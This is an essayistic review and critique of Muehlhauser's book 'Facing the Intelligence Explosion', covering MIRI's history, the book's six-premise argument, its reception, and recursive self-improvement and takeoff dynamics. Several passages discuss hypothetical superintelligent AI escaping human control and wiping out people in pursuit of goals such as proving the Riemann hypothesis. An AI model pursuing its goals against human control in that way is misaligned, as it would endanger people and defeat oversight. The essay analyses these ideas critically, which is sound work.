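# Luke Muehlhauser's "Facing the Intelligence Explosion"

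## The book, its author and its readers

*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* is a short popular book by Luke Muehlhauser about what happens once machines become better than people at designing machines. He wrote it as a series of web essays, beginning in 2011, and published it as an ebook in 2013, when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Muehlhauser predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence this century, and he expects this to be the most important event in human history. He calls it the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines that are good at designing machines produce ever more capable ones. The loop would end in superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. He concludes that people have to work out how to make a superintelligence's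 goals safe before anybody builds one.

The book has fifteen chapters. Chapters two to six cover rational thinking and the ways human minds go wrong, and the thirteenth is called "Intelligence Explosion".

### From evangelical to director

Muehlhauser grew up an evangelical Christian. In the first chapter, *My Own Story*, he tells how he lost his faith and started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, where he explained philosophers' papers in plain English. He remained interested in how confident he had once been of things for which he had no evidence, and around the middle of 2010 this interest led him to Less Wrong, a website about rational thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started the year before.

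Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. "Singularity" was an older, vaguer name for the event that Muehlhauser's book predicts. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders' stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. "Friendly AI" was the Institute's term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humans, which people now more often call "aligned". By 2010 the Institute's stated mission was the more cautious one of developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and was running the Institute by November.

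The Institute changed its name during his tenure. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to take a new name so that people would stop confusing the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January and gave a second reason for the change: researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan".

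### Good's paragraph

On Less Wrong, Muehlhauser came across a paragraph about ultraintelligent machines by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and published the paper in 1965; flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the paragraph in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than the people who built it and could design an even better machine. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

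Muehlhauser writes that the paragraph "ran me over like a train", because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely if scientific progress continued. He had already concluded from reading David Hume and the moral psychologist Joshua Greene that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values. He read nearly everything Yudkowsky had written, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

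A week is not long, and the inference has a gap. It works well enough for one round. People built the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, so it should be able to build something at least as good as itself and probably better. But an explosion needs many rounds, with gains that don't shrink too fast from one to the next, and the paragraph's only support for that is the word "unquestionably".

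Good also made an argument about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a passage that Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good replied that anybody who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. If he is right, machines will not stay at the human level for long.

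Muehlhauser's quotation of the paragraph stops one clause early. In the original, the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The omission is odd because the book's thesis is that nobody yet knows how to keep such a machine under control. Barrat observes that writers on the subject often leave this clause out.

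The omission matters a little more because the book's blurb lists Good among the luminaries who "have warned us about this". In 1965, though, Good was mostly recommending that people build an ultraintelligent machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early, and the missing clause is the closest his famous paragraph comes to a warning. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note from that year, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

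Good wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, a judgement included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. His belief that the machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up far better, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

### From web series to ebook

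In August 2011 the Institute launched IntelligenceExplosion.com, a website that MIRI (2011) described as an easy introduction for laymen and researchers. Muehlhauser's essays were a separate project that began the same year at another address, under the title *Facing the Singularity*, and later moved to IntelligenceExplosion.com.

Muehlhauser wrote the book in public and revised it as he went. Readers reported typos, dead links and weak sentences on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, which he opened on Less Wrong, and he fixed many of them. He was unhappy with the first version of "Intelligence Explosion", the chapter that contains the book's central claim, so he took it down and posted a rewritten one. He began recording the earlier chapters as a podcast while he was still writing the last two. Florent Berthet translated the book into French, and David Althaus and Dominik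 Seitz translated it into German.

The ebook followed in April 2013. MIRI's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* announced it in three file formats, with a suggested price of $2.99, no minimum, and all proceeds going to the Institute's research. Timelines dates publication to 1 February, but April is the better date, because MIRI's announcement is from 13 April and the earliest dated reader reviews are from the same month. MIRI also announced on 13 April that it would put less effort into public outreach.

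By then the title no longer included "Singularity", though the first chapter still uses the word. One reader on the discussion page thought the change was a mistake. He saw it as part of MIRI's effort to distance itself from hype, and argued that an emotional piece of writing needed the more exciting word, which would also sell more copies. He may have been right about sales, but the new title names the mechanism Muehlhauser argues for, and Muehlhauser says in the first chapter that his case does not depend on the "accelerating change" version of the Singularity associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

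The blurb also changed. In the older version, machines surpass human abilities "and the human era will be over". A reader objected that people might well live on after a good outcome, which could be the start of a "humane era", and someone replied that iron is still in use although the Iron Age has ended. The present front page omits the phrase. "Earth's history" became "our history" after another reader asked whether the origin of life didn't count. One revision instead made the blurb more confident. The old text said that navigating the event wisely "may be" the most important thing people can ever do, and this was changed to "will be".

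### The argument in six premises

The book's argument has six premises, spread over many chapters with long stretches of preparation between them. Muehlhauser also defended most of these premises in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in August 2012.

1. Machines can have intelligence. Intelligence in the book's sense is an agent's power to achieve its goals across many environments, divided by the resources it uses, and nothing in that definition calls for a living brain. On Reddit Muehlhauser called human brains "an existence proof" that information processing is enough.
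2. The human level is no ceiling. A machine's "neurons" could signal at the speed of light, he told the Reddit audience, and its brain could be as big as a warehouse.
3. Self-improvement feeds on itself. This is Good's loop.
4. The outcome then depends on what the machines want. People would lose any contest with them, so the future would go to whatever goals the machines happened to have.
5. We cannot yet give them the right goals. What humans want is a very specific set of things among all possible motivations, and nobody knows how to translate it into precise mathematics.
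6. So safety research must outpace capability research. In 2012 Muehlhauser counted fewer than five people doing serious technical work on Friendly AI full time.

Rejecting one premise does not require rejecting them all. Someone who rejects premise 3 and expects machines to surpass people through several decades of ordinary engineering can still accept premises 4 and 5, though with much less urgency. Premise 6 also depends on an unstated assumption that the safety problem has a solution. Muehlhauser conceded on Reddit that Friendly AI "might turn out to be incoherent and therefore impossible", and added that nobody would know without trying.

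### What readers made of it

Readers on Less Wrong liked the prose. One found the "chatty, informal style" much easier to read than Muehlhauser's formal writing. He read the book's introduction to rationality with ease, though he thought an earlier Muehlhauser article on the subject defined its terms more precisely. Another had posted the chapter "Why Spock is Not Rational" on Facebook, judging it introductory enough for friends.

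But most of these people already knew the material, and some wondered how a newcomer would cope. One asked, "Who is this site for?" Muehlhauser said he would try to answer later and wished he had more time to test chapters on an audience. His post announcing the *Facing the Singularity podcast* comes close to an answer, which is that the chapters were for convinced people to give to unconvinced ones. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a backer of the Institute, had been passing chapters around as concise explanations of the key steps in the standard case for Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser wrote that this was "exactly the purpose for which I'm writing them".

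One Goodreads reviewer calls *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* "my new weapon of choice" for persuading others that AI is coming and could go very well or very badly. The book's Goodreads page shows 183 ratings, with an average of about 3.8 out of five, and 18 written reviews. Most people who download a nearly free ebook from MIRI went looking for it, so the average is poor evidence of how other people would respond to it. The complaints are fairly consistent. A reviewer who thought the book an excellent introduction estimated that a third of the text was quotation from other articles and posts. A software professional found every point trivial. In 2018 another reader complained that the main idea, the gap between spending on AI's capabilities and spending on its safety, gets only one or two chapters and no thorough treatment. The table of contents supports this complaint.

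A different worry, raised by a commenter on Less Wrong, was that the public would read the first chapter as "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!" Another commenter thought the risk was small, since most readers would be atheists and "it's like a religion" was the usual criticism anyway. This commenter added that an association with atheism might even help. The first commenter was not persuaded, because the book could just as easily look like a religion substitute for atheists.

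Muehlhauser anticipates the charge of fanaticism in *My Own Story*. He imagines a critic saying that Luke grew up expecting a super-powerful being to arrive and end the world, lost his faith, missed the sense of epic purpose and found a new source of it. Muehlhauser replies that this is "psychologizing" and doesn't address the evidence, though he grants that facts about his psychology are some evidence about how far to trust him. He doesn't recall ever feeling that Christ's return was imminent, but he admits to a weakness for epic things like the band Muse and the film *Avatar*. He also appeals to his reputation. Readers of his atheism blog who had thought the Singularity "pretty kooky" took a second look because he did, and he says the Institute made him director partly because its staff had seen him change his mind in response to argument.

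The remark about psychologizing matters most, because a writer's motives affect how far readers should trust his word but not whether Good's inference is sound. Muehlhauser's appeal to his reputation conflicts with this point, since he is asking readers to rely on his word, and his witnesses are people who already trusted him. He seems to have recognized the problem. He breaks off the defence, tells readers to take him with "a solid serving of salt", and refers them to the arguments in later chapters.

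### Reach and afterlife

Reviews by critics or scholars are much harder to find than comments by readers, and the book's influence outside its own circle looks small. A Computer History Museum biography of Muehlhauser mentions it under its old title. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the book that brought this kind of argument to a wide public. Muehlhauser had recommended it on Reddit while Bostrom was still writing it. Oxford University Press published it, it became a *New York Times* best-seller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

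Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 and went to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In May 2012, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had published his reasons for not recommending the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, to donors. Muehlhauser then worked as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, and later led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. In *About*, a note on the book's website that he revised after leaving MIRI, he still presents the book as his attempt to explain why he came to take the intelligence explosion seriously "and what I think we can do to prepare for it".

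## Rationality, intelligence and why machines could surpass us

Muehlhauser argues for premises 1 and 2 in three short chapters, seven to nine. Five chapters on how to think come before them, and chapter ten is about facing conclusions one would rather avoid.

### Why a book on AI opens with rationality

In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, Muehlhauser calls his understanding of rationality "the main reason I take the problems of machine superintelligence seriously". He uses the word in a technical sense, in which logic, probability theory and decision theory set the standards for how people should reason and act. Psychologists study how people actually reason and act, and a cognitive bias is a particular way of breaking one of those standards.

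Logic deals in certainties, and Muehlhauser uses probability for everything else. In his Bayesian view, a probability measures how likely a claim is given whatever else you believe, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for how far new evidence should change it. Decision theory adds desires. You give each possible outcome a number for how much you want it (its utility), multiply by its probability, and add up the results. His example in *The Laws of Thought* is a parent with an injured leg who could send a young daughter across a freeway for ice cream. Getting the ice cream has a utility of 40 and a probability of 60%. The daughter's death has a utility of −274,000 and a probability of 5%. The sum is 0.6 × 40 − 0.05 × 274,000 = −13,676, so the parent should not send her.

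John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms must maximize expected utility to act consistently with them. Muehlhauser treats the matter as settled, but he describes only one of the axioms, that anybody who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. That axiom is among the easiest to accept, and philosophers still argue about some of the others. Muehlhauser also dismisses frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something would happen in a long run of repeated experiments, but the paper he cites gives fifteen arguments against *finite* frequentism, a different version of the theory.

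*Why Spock is Not Rational* addresses a misunderstanding of rationality through Spock, the logical officer in *Star Trek*, who expects emotional aliens to behave logically despite plenty of evidence that they won't. Muehlhauser considers this bad reasoning. If intuition wins more chess games than deliberation does, a rational player uses intuition. He discusses rationality before AI because people who disagree about the laws of thought will argue over facts for a long time before noticing that they disagree about how to establish facts. He ran into this problem himself in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, where he told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that he suspected they differed over methods of reasoning.

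*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* describes the biases. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked students to rank statements about her by likelihood. The students thought it more likely that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Muehlhauser adds that knowledgeable people are more prone to several biases because they are better at rebutting arguments they dislike. He recommends asking why your first judgement might be wrong, and doing the calculation when the question is important.

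Muehlhauser also writes that people who really want to know what is true will spend "thousands of hours" on this kind of study. On the discussion page for *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader wondered whether he meant hundreds. The reader had timed himself on 1% of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and estimated that the whole series would take just over 60 hours. Someone answered that thousands was about right, perhaps as half an hour a day for twelve years. A further reply was that thousands of hours make an expert, and not everybody needs to be one. Muehlhauser had said much the same in chapter two, where he mentions people who would get further by studying rationality less and working on their social skills.

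In *Not Built to Think About AI*, Muehlhauser applies the biases to AI. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and their only examples of superhuman machines come from films in which humans win at the last minute.

These chapters mostly prepare the reader for the argument. The Linda problem doesn't make it more likely that a machine can think, and readers can follow Good's paragraph without having heard of Bayes. But expected utility comes back later as a description of the machine. Muehlhauser says a flawless AI would use the same system to achieve its goals, and premise 4 relies on that picture. The biases are also modest evidence for premise 2, because if human thinking falls this far short of a known standard, there is room for something better.

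The rule from Linda's case also applies to Muehlhauser's own warning, which has many parts, though he doesn't apply it there. If each of the first five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. In chapter six he applies the rule to the optimists, whose happy ending needs several things to go right, and says that disaster can come in many ways. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe would still be ample reason to act, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the daughter and the freeway, but the book's blurb is much more confident than that.

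### Onoda in the jungle

*Don't Flinch Away* comes between the argument that machines can surpass people and the chapters on what would follow. Its example is Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who held out on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, nearly thirty years after Japan surrendered. People dropped leaflets and left newspapers, and relatives called to him over loudspeakers, but he found something suspicious in all of it.

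Muehlhauser advises readers to leave themselves a line of retreat. Before weighing the evidence for an unwelcome claim, they should imagine that it is true and work out what they would do, so that it becomes less frightening. One reader on the discussion page could not find a line of retreat, saying that believing in an imminent Singularity would bring a duty to put everything into it and give up other good work.

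The advice is sound, but it applies to believers as much as doubters. A person convinced of the intelligence explosion can explain away every objection, just as Onoda explained away every leaflet. Muehlhauser does say that you must weigh the evidence fairly, and that he rejects some beliefs that scare him. But putting a chapter on flinching just before the alarming chapters encourages readers to treat their own doubts as cowardice.

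### What the book means by intelligence

In the party game Taboo, players describe a word without using the obvious clues. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Muehlhauser proposes that people who argue about machine intelligence do the same, replacing the word with what they mean by it. He starts from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, in which the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They identified the common features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, relates to success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Together, these features define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

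This definition is less neutral than it looks. The word "goal" occurs in none of the 18 collective definitions, which are mostly about learning and understanding, but in nine of the AI researchers' 18, including Legg and Hutter's own. They answer that learning and understanding are implicit, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. That seems fair. The definition is also practical because, as Muehlhauser points out in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), people can measure performance from outside without settling whether the machine is conscious. This makes Premise 1 much easier to defend, since a machine only has to perform well to count as intelligent.

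Then he imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. He could now achieve far more goals in far more places, but hardly anybody would say that he had become more intelligent. So he divides the resources out:

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

"Facing the Intelligence Explosion" defines optimization power as the ability to achieve goals across many environments. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes bees, which build hives but not dams, and IBM's Watson, which beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but would be helpless in a lake.

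Jaan Tallinn suggested correcting the formula to say "given initial resources", because acquiring resources is one of the things a capable agent does. Somebody who starts with a hundred dollars and builds a ten-billion-dollar company has used enormous resources by the end. Muehlhauser's formula counts all of them against her, while Tallinn's counts only the hundred dollars. The difference matters in a book about machines that might gather vast resources. Muehlhauser posted the suggestion on the discussion page and replied "Fair enough", but he left the chapter unchanged because the qualification "breaks the flow".

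The division has a deeper problem, which came up three years before he wrote the chapter. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who had told him that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". Yudkowsky measures optimization in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are as good as the one the agent reached. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The formula gives them equal intelligence, but the second mind is much better at searching. About one outcome in a trillion is as good as a 40-bit result, so a trillion blind guesses would probably find one. Only about one in a trillion trillion is as good as an 80-bit result, and two trillion blind guesses would almost certainly miss.

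Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving", and said he might have to settle for a ranking in which the more intelligent agent does better with the same resources. Muehlhauser also called the definition imprecise in 2013, but pointed out that engineers had made good progress on self-driving cars without a precise definition of a self-driving car. A ranking is enough for premise 2, which requires only that something can rank above us.

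### Whether AI "must" come

*Superstition in Retreat* argues partly from history. People once blamed lightning, disease and madness on gods and demons, and gave up each explanation as science found a better one. Muehlhauser expects people will likewise give up the belief that machines can never have general intelligence. He describes a cartoon from a 1999 book by Ray Kurzweil, in which a man tapes up lists of things only humans can do and the lists fall down almost as fast. He says machines are beginning to do even science. In 2009 a robot called Adam, programmed with what people knew about yeast, formed its own hypotheses, tested them and made original discoveries.

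Muehlhauser then makes his main claim: "AI is coming. It must come, if scientific progress continues". He reasons that intelligence runs on information processing, and that things other than "human meat" can process information. A reader on the discussion page asked whether "must" meant that science needs AI in order to progress, that progress will inevitably produce AI, or that people have a duty to build it. Muehlhauser means the second, since he says in chapter ten that AI is "inevitable if scientific progress continues".

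If brains are not the only possible platform for intelligence, then AI is possible, but Muehlhauser's argument doesn't show that it is inevitable. That would also require people to keep wanting and funding AI, to be clever enough to build it, and never to be permanently stopped. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* uses the same robot, Adam, as an example but is more cautious about what comes next, saying that "we may one day design" a machine that is better than people at designing AI. The evidence in 2011 supported only this more cautious claim, since Adam's work was limited to yeast.

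### Five advantages

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser describes the human level of intelligence as an accident, the result of constraints like slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. He considers the gap between Einstein and a village idiot tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse, though it seems large. He then lists five ways a machine could do better: speed, serial depth, computational resources, rationality, and access to its own workings.

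Muehlhauser writes that human nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and that a machine can transmit them about four million times faster. This ratio is correct for signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 million metres per second. That is the best case, since light in glass fibre is about a third slower.

Signals that travel four million times faster wouldn't necessarily make a machine think four million times faster. At 75 metres per second, a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in two thousandths of a second, and the neurons then need time to respond. If signals travelled instantly and nothing else changed, a person might think a few times faster. A machine's speed also depends on how long each operation takes and how many operations it needs, and today's models need a great many. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at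 batch speed* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task to earn the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of nine tests. It spent more than four minutes on a problem before producing its first word. A person might well be slower on the same tasks, but not by a factor of millions.

Muehlhauser's argument about serial depth has held up better. He says the brain can't rapidly carry out a computation of more than about a hundred steps in a row, so it does many things at once, while a machine can run long sequences quickly and also do many things at once. Current reasoning models work in long sequences, writing out intermediate text in which each piece depends on the pieces before it. O'Shei gives a total of 275 million tokens (words or parts of words) for Fable 5.2's run.

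The most obvious advantage of machines is computational resources. The skull limits the size of a human brain, but an AI could be as big as a building or a city, and companies now run their models in data centres the size of warehouses. Under the book's own definition, though, a machine that has twice the hardware and achieves twice as much is more powerful but no more intelligent, because the formula divides achievement by the resources used. People living alongside such a machine will care about its power, so the later premises are about optimization power, and chapter seven's division by resources matters little to those premises.

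### Designed minds and trained ones

For his last two advantages, Muehlhauser assumes that people will design the machine's thinking. He writes that builders could base it "from the ground up" on approximations of ideal Bayesian reasoning, which he calls "already" a leading paradigm. He adds that people can barely see or edit their own mental algorithms, while machines can do both. One of his examples is EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb. Others around Less Wrong had similar expectations. A commenter on the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue* described the plan there as learning algorithms plus a universal prior (a starting probability for every hypothesis a computer could express) "on top of sound decision theory".

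AI developers took another route. They start with a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, and a computer gradually changes those numbers until the network predicts text well. Further training then rewards it for doing tasks well. Nobody writes in its beliefs or its rules of inference. Researchers can see every number but can explain only part of what the numbers do together, and the model has no reliable access to its own workings either. Anybody who has the file can copy it or change any number in it, but it is hard to know which number to change, so developers mostly improve a model by training it further or training a new one. Whether AI can take over that work is a question about the self-improvement loop.

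Yudkowsky partly defends the Bayesian expectation. He told Scientific American, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that any process which produces an accurate map of the world has "Bayesian structure buried somewhere inside it", even if it never represents a probability explicitly. So a network that predicts well must be doing something right by Bayes' standard. But Muehlhauser argued that builders could put good reasoning in on purpose, and they can't easily check buried structure. A network trained on human writing may also pick up human mistakes.

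The chapter's list of advantages, which it calls partial, omits a machine's ability to learn from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. That advantage turned out to be very important. The wrong guess about design only slightly weakens premise 2, because machines can surpass people by a route that nobody planned.

### How far machines have come

Muehlhauser faulted Watson for its narrowness, and the Remote Labor Index is a good measure of how much has changed since. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the test. AI agents attempt 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's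 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard at launch, and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Better models explain only part of this. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while its rivals had $50. By the book's definition of intelligence, that extra money should count against Fable 5.

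The rise is nonetheless very fast, but Fable 5.2 still fails at more than half of the projects. The index measures only whether a machine has matched a professional, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it had surpassed one. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on average. The next month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. So machines have not yet passed the human level across ordinary work as a whole.

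In mathematics, AI has helped solve a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced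 me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so the credit belongs to both. The proof is better evidence for premise 2 than anything Muehlhauser had in 2013, though it comes from a field where a computer can check the answer, which is not true of most freelance work.

In chapter six, Muehlhauser gives proving the Riemann hypothesis as one of two examples of a goal that would lead a superhuman AI to wipe people out, since they are made of atoms it could use and might try to stop it. The proof has now arrived without that happening, but this doesn't refute him. He was imagining a superintelligence that cared only about its goal, whereas Claude was helping a mathematician with a problem.

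## The intelligence explosion and how fast it would be

Chapter thirteen is the one Muehlhauser took down and rewrote. In fewer than a thousand words, it has to support both premise 3, that self-improvement leads to further self-improvement, and premise 4, that the outcome then depends on the machines' goals.

*Intelligence Explosion* opens with two disembodied spirits watching a universe in which nothing has aimed at anything for nine billion years. Then a molecule on a rocky planet copies itself. Some of the copies contain errors, and a few of these errors produce better copiers, which soon outnumber the original. One spirit wonders whether this will lead to squirrels. The other finds the idea absurd, because at roughly the present rate no squirrel could appear until long after the heat death of the universe. The sceptical spirit is wrong because it extrapolates from a time before anything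 copied itself. Muehlhauser wants readers to avoid the same mistake when they think about self-improving machines.

### Chimpanzees and a small difference

Natural selection is a slow search. Each generation varies slightly and randomly from the last, and the variants that copy themselves best spread. A programmer has foresight and, according to Muehlhauser, can make innovations in a day that evolution couldn't have found in billions of years.

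As evidence that better thinking is beneficial, Muehlhauser cites the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The two species share 99% of their coding DNA, but humans domesticated crops, which led to settled life, trade, writing, specialised work, science and eventually space travel. An observer might have guessed that the human brain would speed things up by only 50% or so. Muehlhauser says the difference between the two species illustrates "how powerful it can be to rewrite an agent's cognitive algorithms".

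The example is weaker than it looks, because everything on that list happened after human brains had more or less stopped changing. People with essentially modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for well over a hundred thousand years before anybody farmed. Their brains made the rest possible, but the growth came from accumulating knowledge and passing it on. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Robin Hanson, the economist who had criticised Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, says that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that a modest difference in brains could have been enough to cross the threshold for doing so. An AI trained on human writing starts past that threshold, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans is poor evidence that it will make another jump of the same size.

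### EURISKO and the baby AI

Muehlhauser then observes that people mostly don't understand their own thinking well enough to rewrite it. Programs don't either, but he expects that they one day will, so the future contains "a feedback loop that the past does not". The phrase is Yudkowsky's, and Muehlhauser quotes most of the argument that follows. The passages on EURISKO and a "baby" AI come from "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post Yudkowsky wrote during a debate with Hanson in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion. The spirit and the squirrel come from another of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, though Muehlhauser turned them into a dialogue.

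Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, the program that revised its own rules of thumb. It also had rules for suggesting new rules, and it could apply these to themselves. For example, Yudkowsky writes in *Recursion, Magic*, also from 2008, that the program began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But Lenat removed its bad rules every morning, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. Eventually its changes stopped leading to more changes, and Lenat couldn't push it any further.

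Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO was far weaker than the person who built it and soon ran out of improvements it could make. A newly built AI would be in the same position. Its programmers would have to use their own knowledge to improve it until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others, and then Good's explosion would begin. Muehlhauser concludes that people would be like chimpanzees watching humans invent fire, writing and guns, and that "we won't be in a position to negotiate with our superiors".

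Muehlhauser deserves credit for including EURISKO, an example of self-improvement failing. It is also the only self-improving AI in the chapter, so the case for the self-improvement loop rests on an argument that a cleverer program would do better. When Muehlhauser quotes Yudkowsky, he leaves out Yudkowsky's admission that what happens when researchers push on their designs "is mainly nothing".

### What a fast takeoff would need

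Muehlhauser makes a larger omission between the two passages he quotes, where Yudkowsky argues that a process of improvement applied to itself should either stall or blow up. Only "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", Yudkowsky says, would get it through the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". Without this passage, the book has no argument about how fast the explosion would be. Muehlhauser never says how long it would take, and the closest he comes to a date is "this century".

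Four things would have to be true for one machine to go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days or months and end up in control. Muehlhauser states the one about a threshold and implies the one about returns, but he doesn't mention the other two.

1. There is a threshold. Below it an AI stalls, and above it improvements lead to further improvements.
2. Returns do not diminish much, at least until the machine is far beyond people.
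3. The machine can make most of the improvements by thinking. If it needs new chips, long experiments or a great deal of money, it has to wait for them.
4. No rival of similar strength is close behind.

Muehlhauser's more technical case is *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 paper he wrote with Anna Salamon, a colleague at the Institute. In a passage that Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, Muehlhauser and Salamon require an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design", a more definite threshold than the book's "sophisticated enough". The AI also needs a motive to improve itself, and they argue that it would have one because a more capable machine is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Their claim is more cautious than the book's, since they say only that this motive "may" start the loop.

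### Size of the gains, length of the rounds

An illustration that is not in the book separates two questions that are easy to run together. Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds one unit of ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. If r = 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total levels off at 2. If r = 1.2, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and the total after ten rounds is

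(1.2¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 26.

After twenty rounds it is about 187.

Yudkowsky gives an example of the first kind in *Recursion, Magic*. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and some compilers also make the code faster. Suppose one makes itself 20% faster and can then find more improvements in the same time. With r at 0.2, the next pass brings the total speedup to 24%, the one after that to 24.8%, and it never exceeds 25%.

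But r can change. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 each round, the total reaches about 13 after ten rounds and levels off near 15, which means the machine improves a great deal and then stops. This requires no special law, only that easy improvements gradually run out, so the keyhole may be wider than Yudkowsky thought.

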